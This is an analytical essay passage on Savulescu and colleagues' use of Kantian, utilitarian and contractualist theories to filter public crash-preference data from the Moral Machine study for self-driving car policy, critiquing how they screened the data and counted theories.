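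Savulescu and colleagues apply this to three theories. In their account, Kantians hold that human dignity forbids trading one person's rights for another's benefit. Utilitarians want the most well-being overall. Contractualists ask what rule people would choose if they didn't know who in the crash they would be.

| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
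| Save more people | No | Yes | Yes | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save women over men | No | No | No | Reject |
| Save younger people | No | Yes | Probably, if the age gap is large | Unsettled |
| Save people without disabilities | No | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, for the most severe disabilities | Unsettled |

The method works best on gender, where it gives a principled reason to ignore a preference that appeared in nearly every country. The verdict on numbers is also reasonable. In a separate study by one of the three philosophers, 107 of 109 participants chose to save five people rather than toss a coin to decide between saving them and saving one other person.

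However, the screening in this example was too lenient. Effects in the Moral Machine data were larger among visitors who opened the written description, but Savulescu and colleagues accept the data as reliable partly because they think it made no difference whether people saw pictures or read descriptions. They also write that people in Eastern countries cared less about saving the young than about saving the lawful. They probably mistook relative scores for absolute ones, because those countries' original results for age were almost all higher than those for legal crossing. More importantly, the preference for saving women nearly disappeared when people could choose equal treatment. The theories ruled out that preference anyway, but they don't rule out favoring the young, so a mistake in the data on age could end up in the policy.

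Counting theories raises the same problem as counting countries. Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that people who don't know which person in a scenario they will be often choose as utilitarians would. They present this as reassuring, but it means that utilitarianism and contractualism are correlated, so their agreement on saving more people is weaker evidence than it seems. All three theories also come from European and American philosophy. Adding Confucian or Islamic ethics might change the conclusions about age or family, and counting several versions of utilitarianism separately could skew the result without any new argument.

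The method is also least helpful in the cases where policymakers most need guidance, when some theories support a popular judgment and others oppose it, as with age. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready procedure for these cases. They suggest giving more weight to theories that better reflect public views, which restores some of the majority influence the method was supposed to limit.

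Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu argue in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendums are too coarse to capture people's reasons. A yes-or-no vote on sparing younger people over older ones, for example, wouldn't show whether voters were picturing a child and an 80-year-old or two adults a year apart in age.

Governments may soon have some experience with collective reflective equilibrium. Bauer (2026) describes a national research program in Singapore, co-led by Savulescu, that is named after the method and includes AI among its subjects. Two countries could usefully test the method by applying it to the same question. If panels in Singapore and Germany used the same theories but started from different public judgments, they might approve different rules for the same car, and the carmaker couldn't use the method to determine which rule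 was right.
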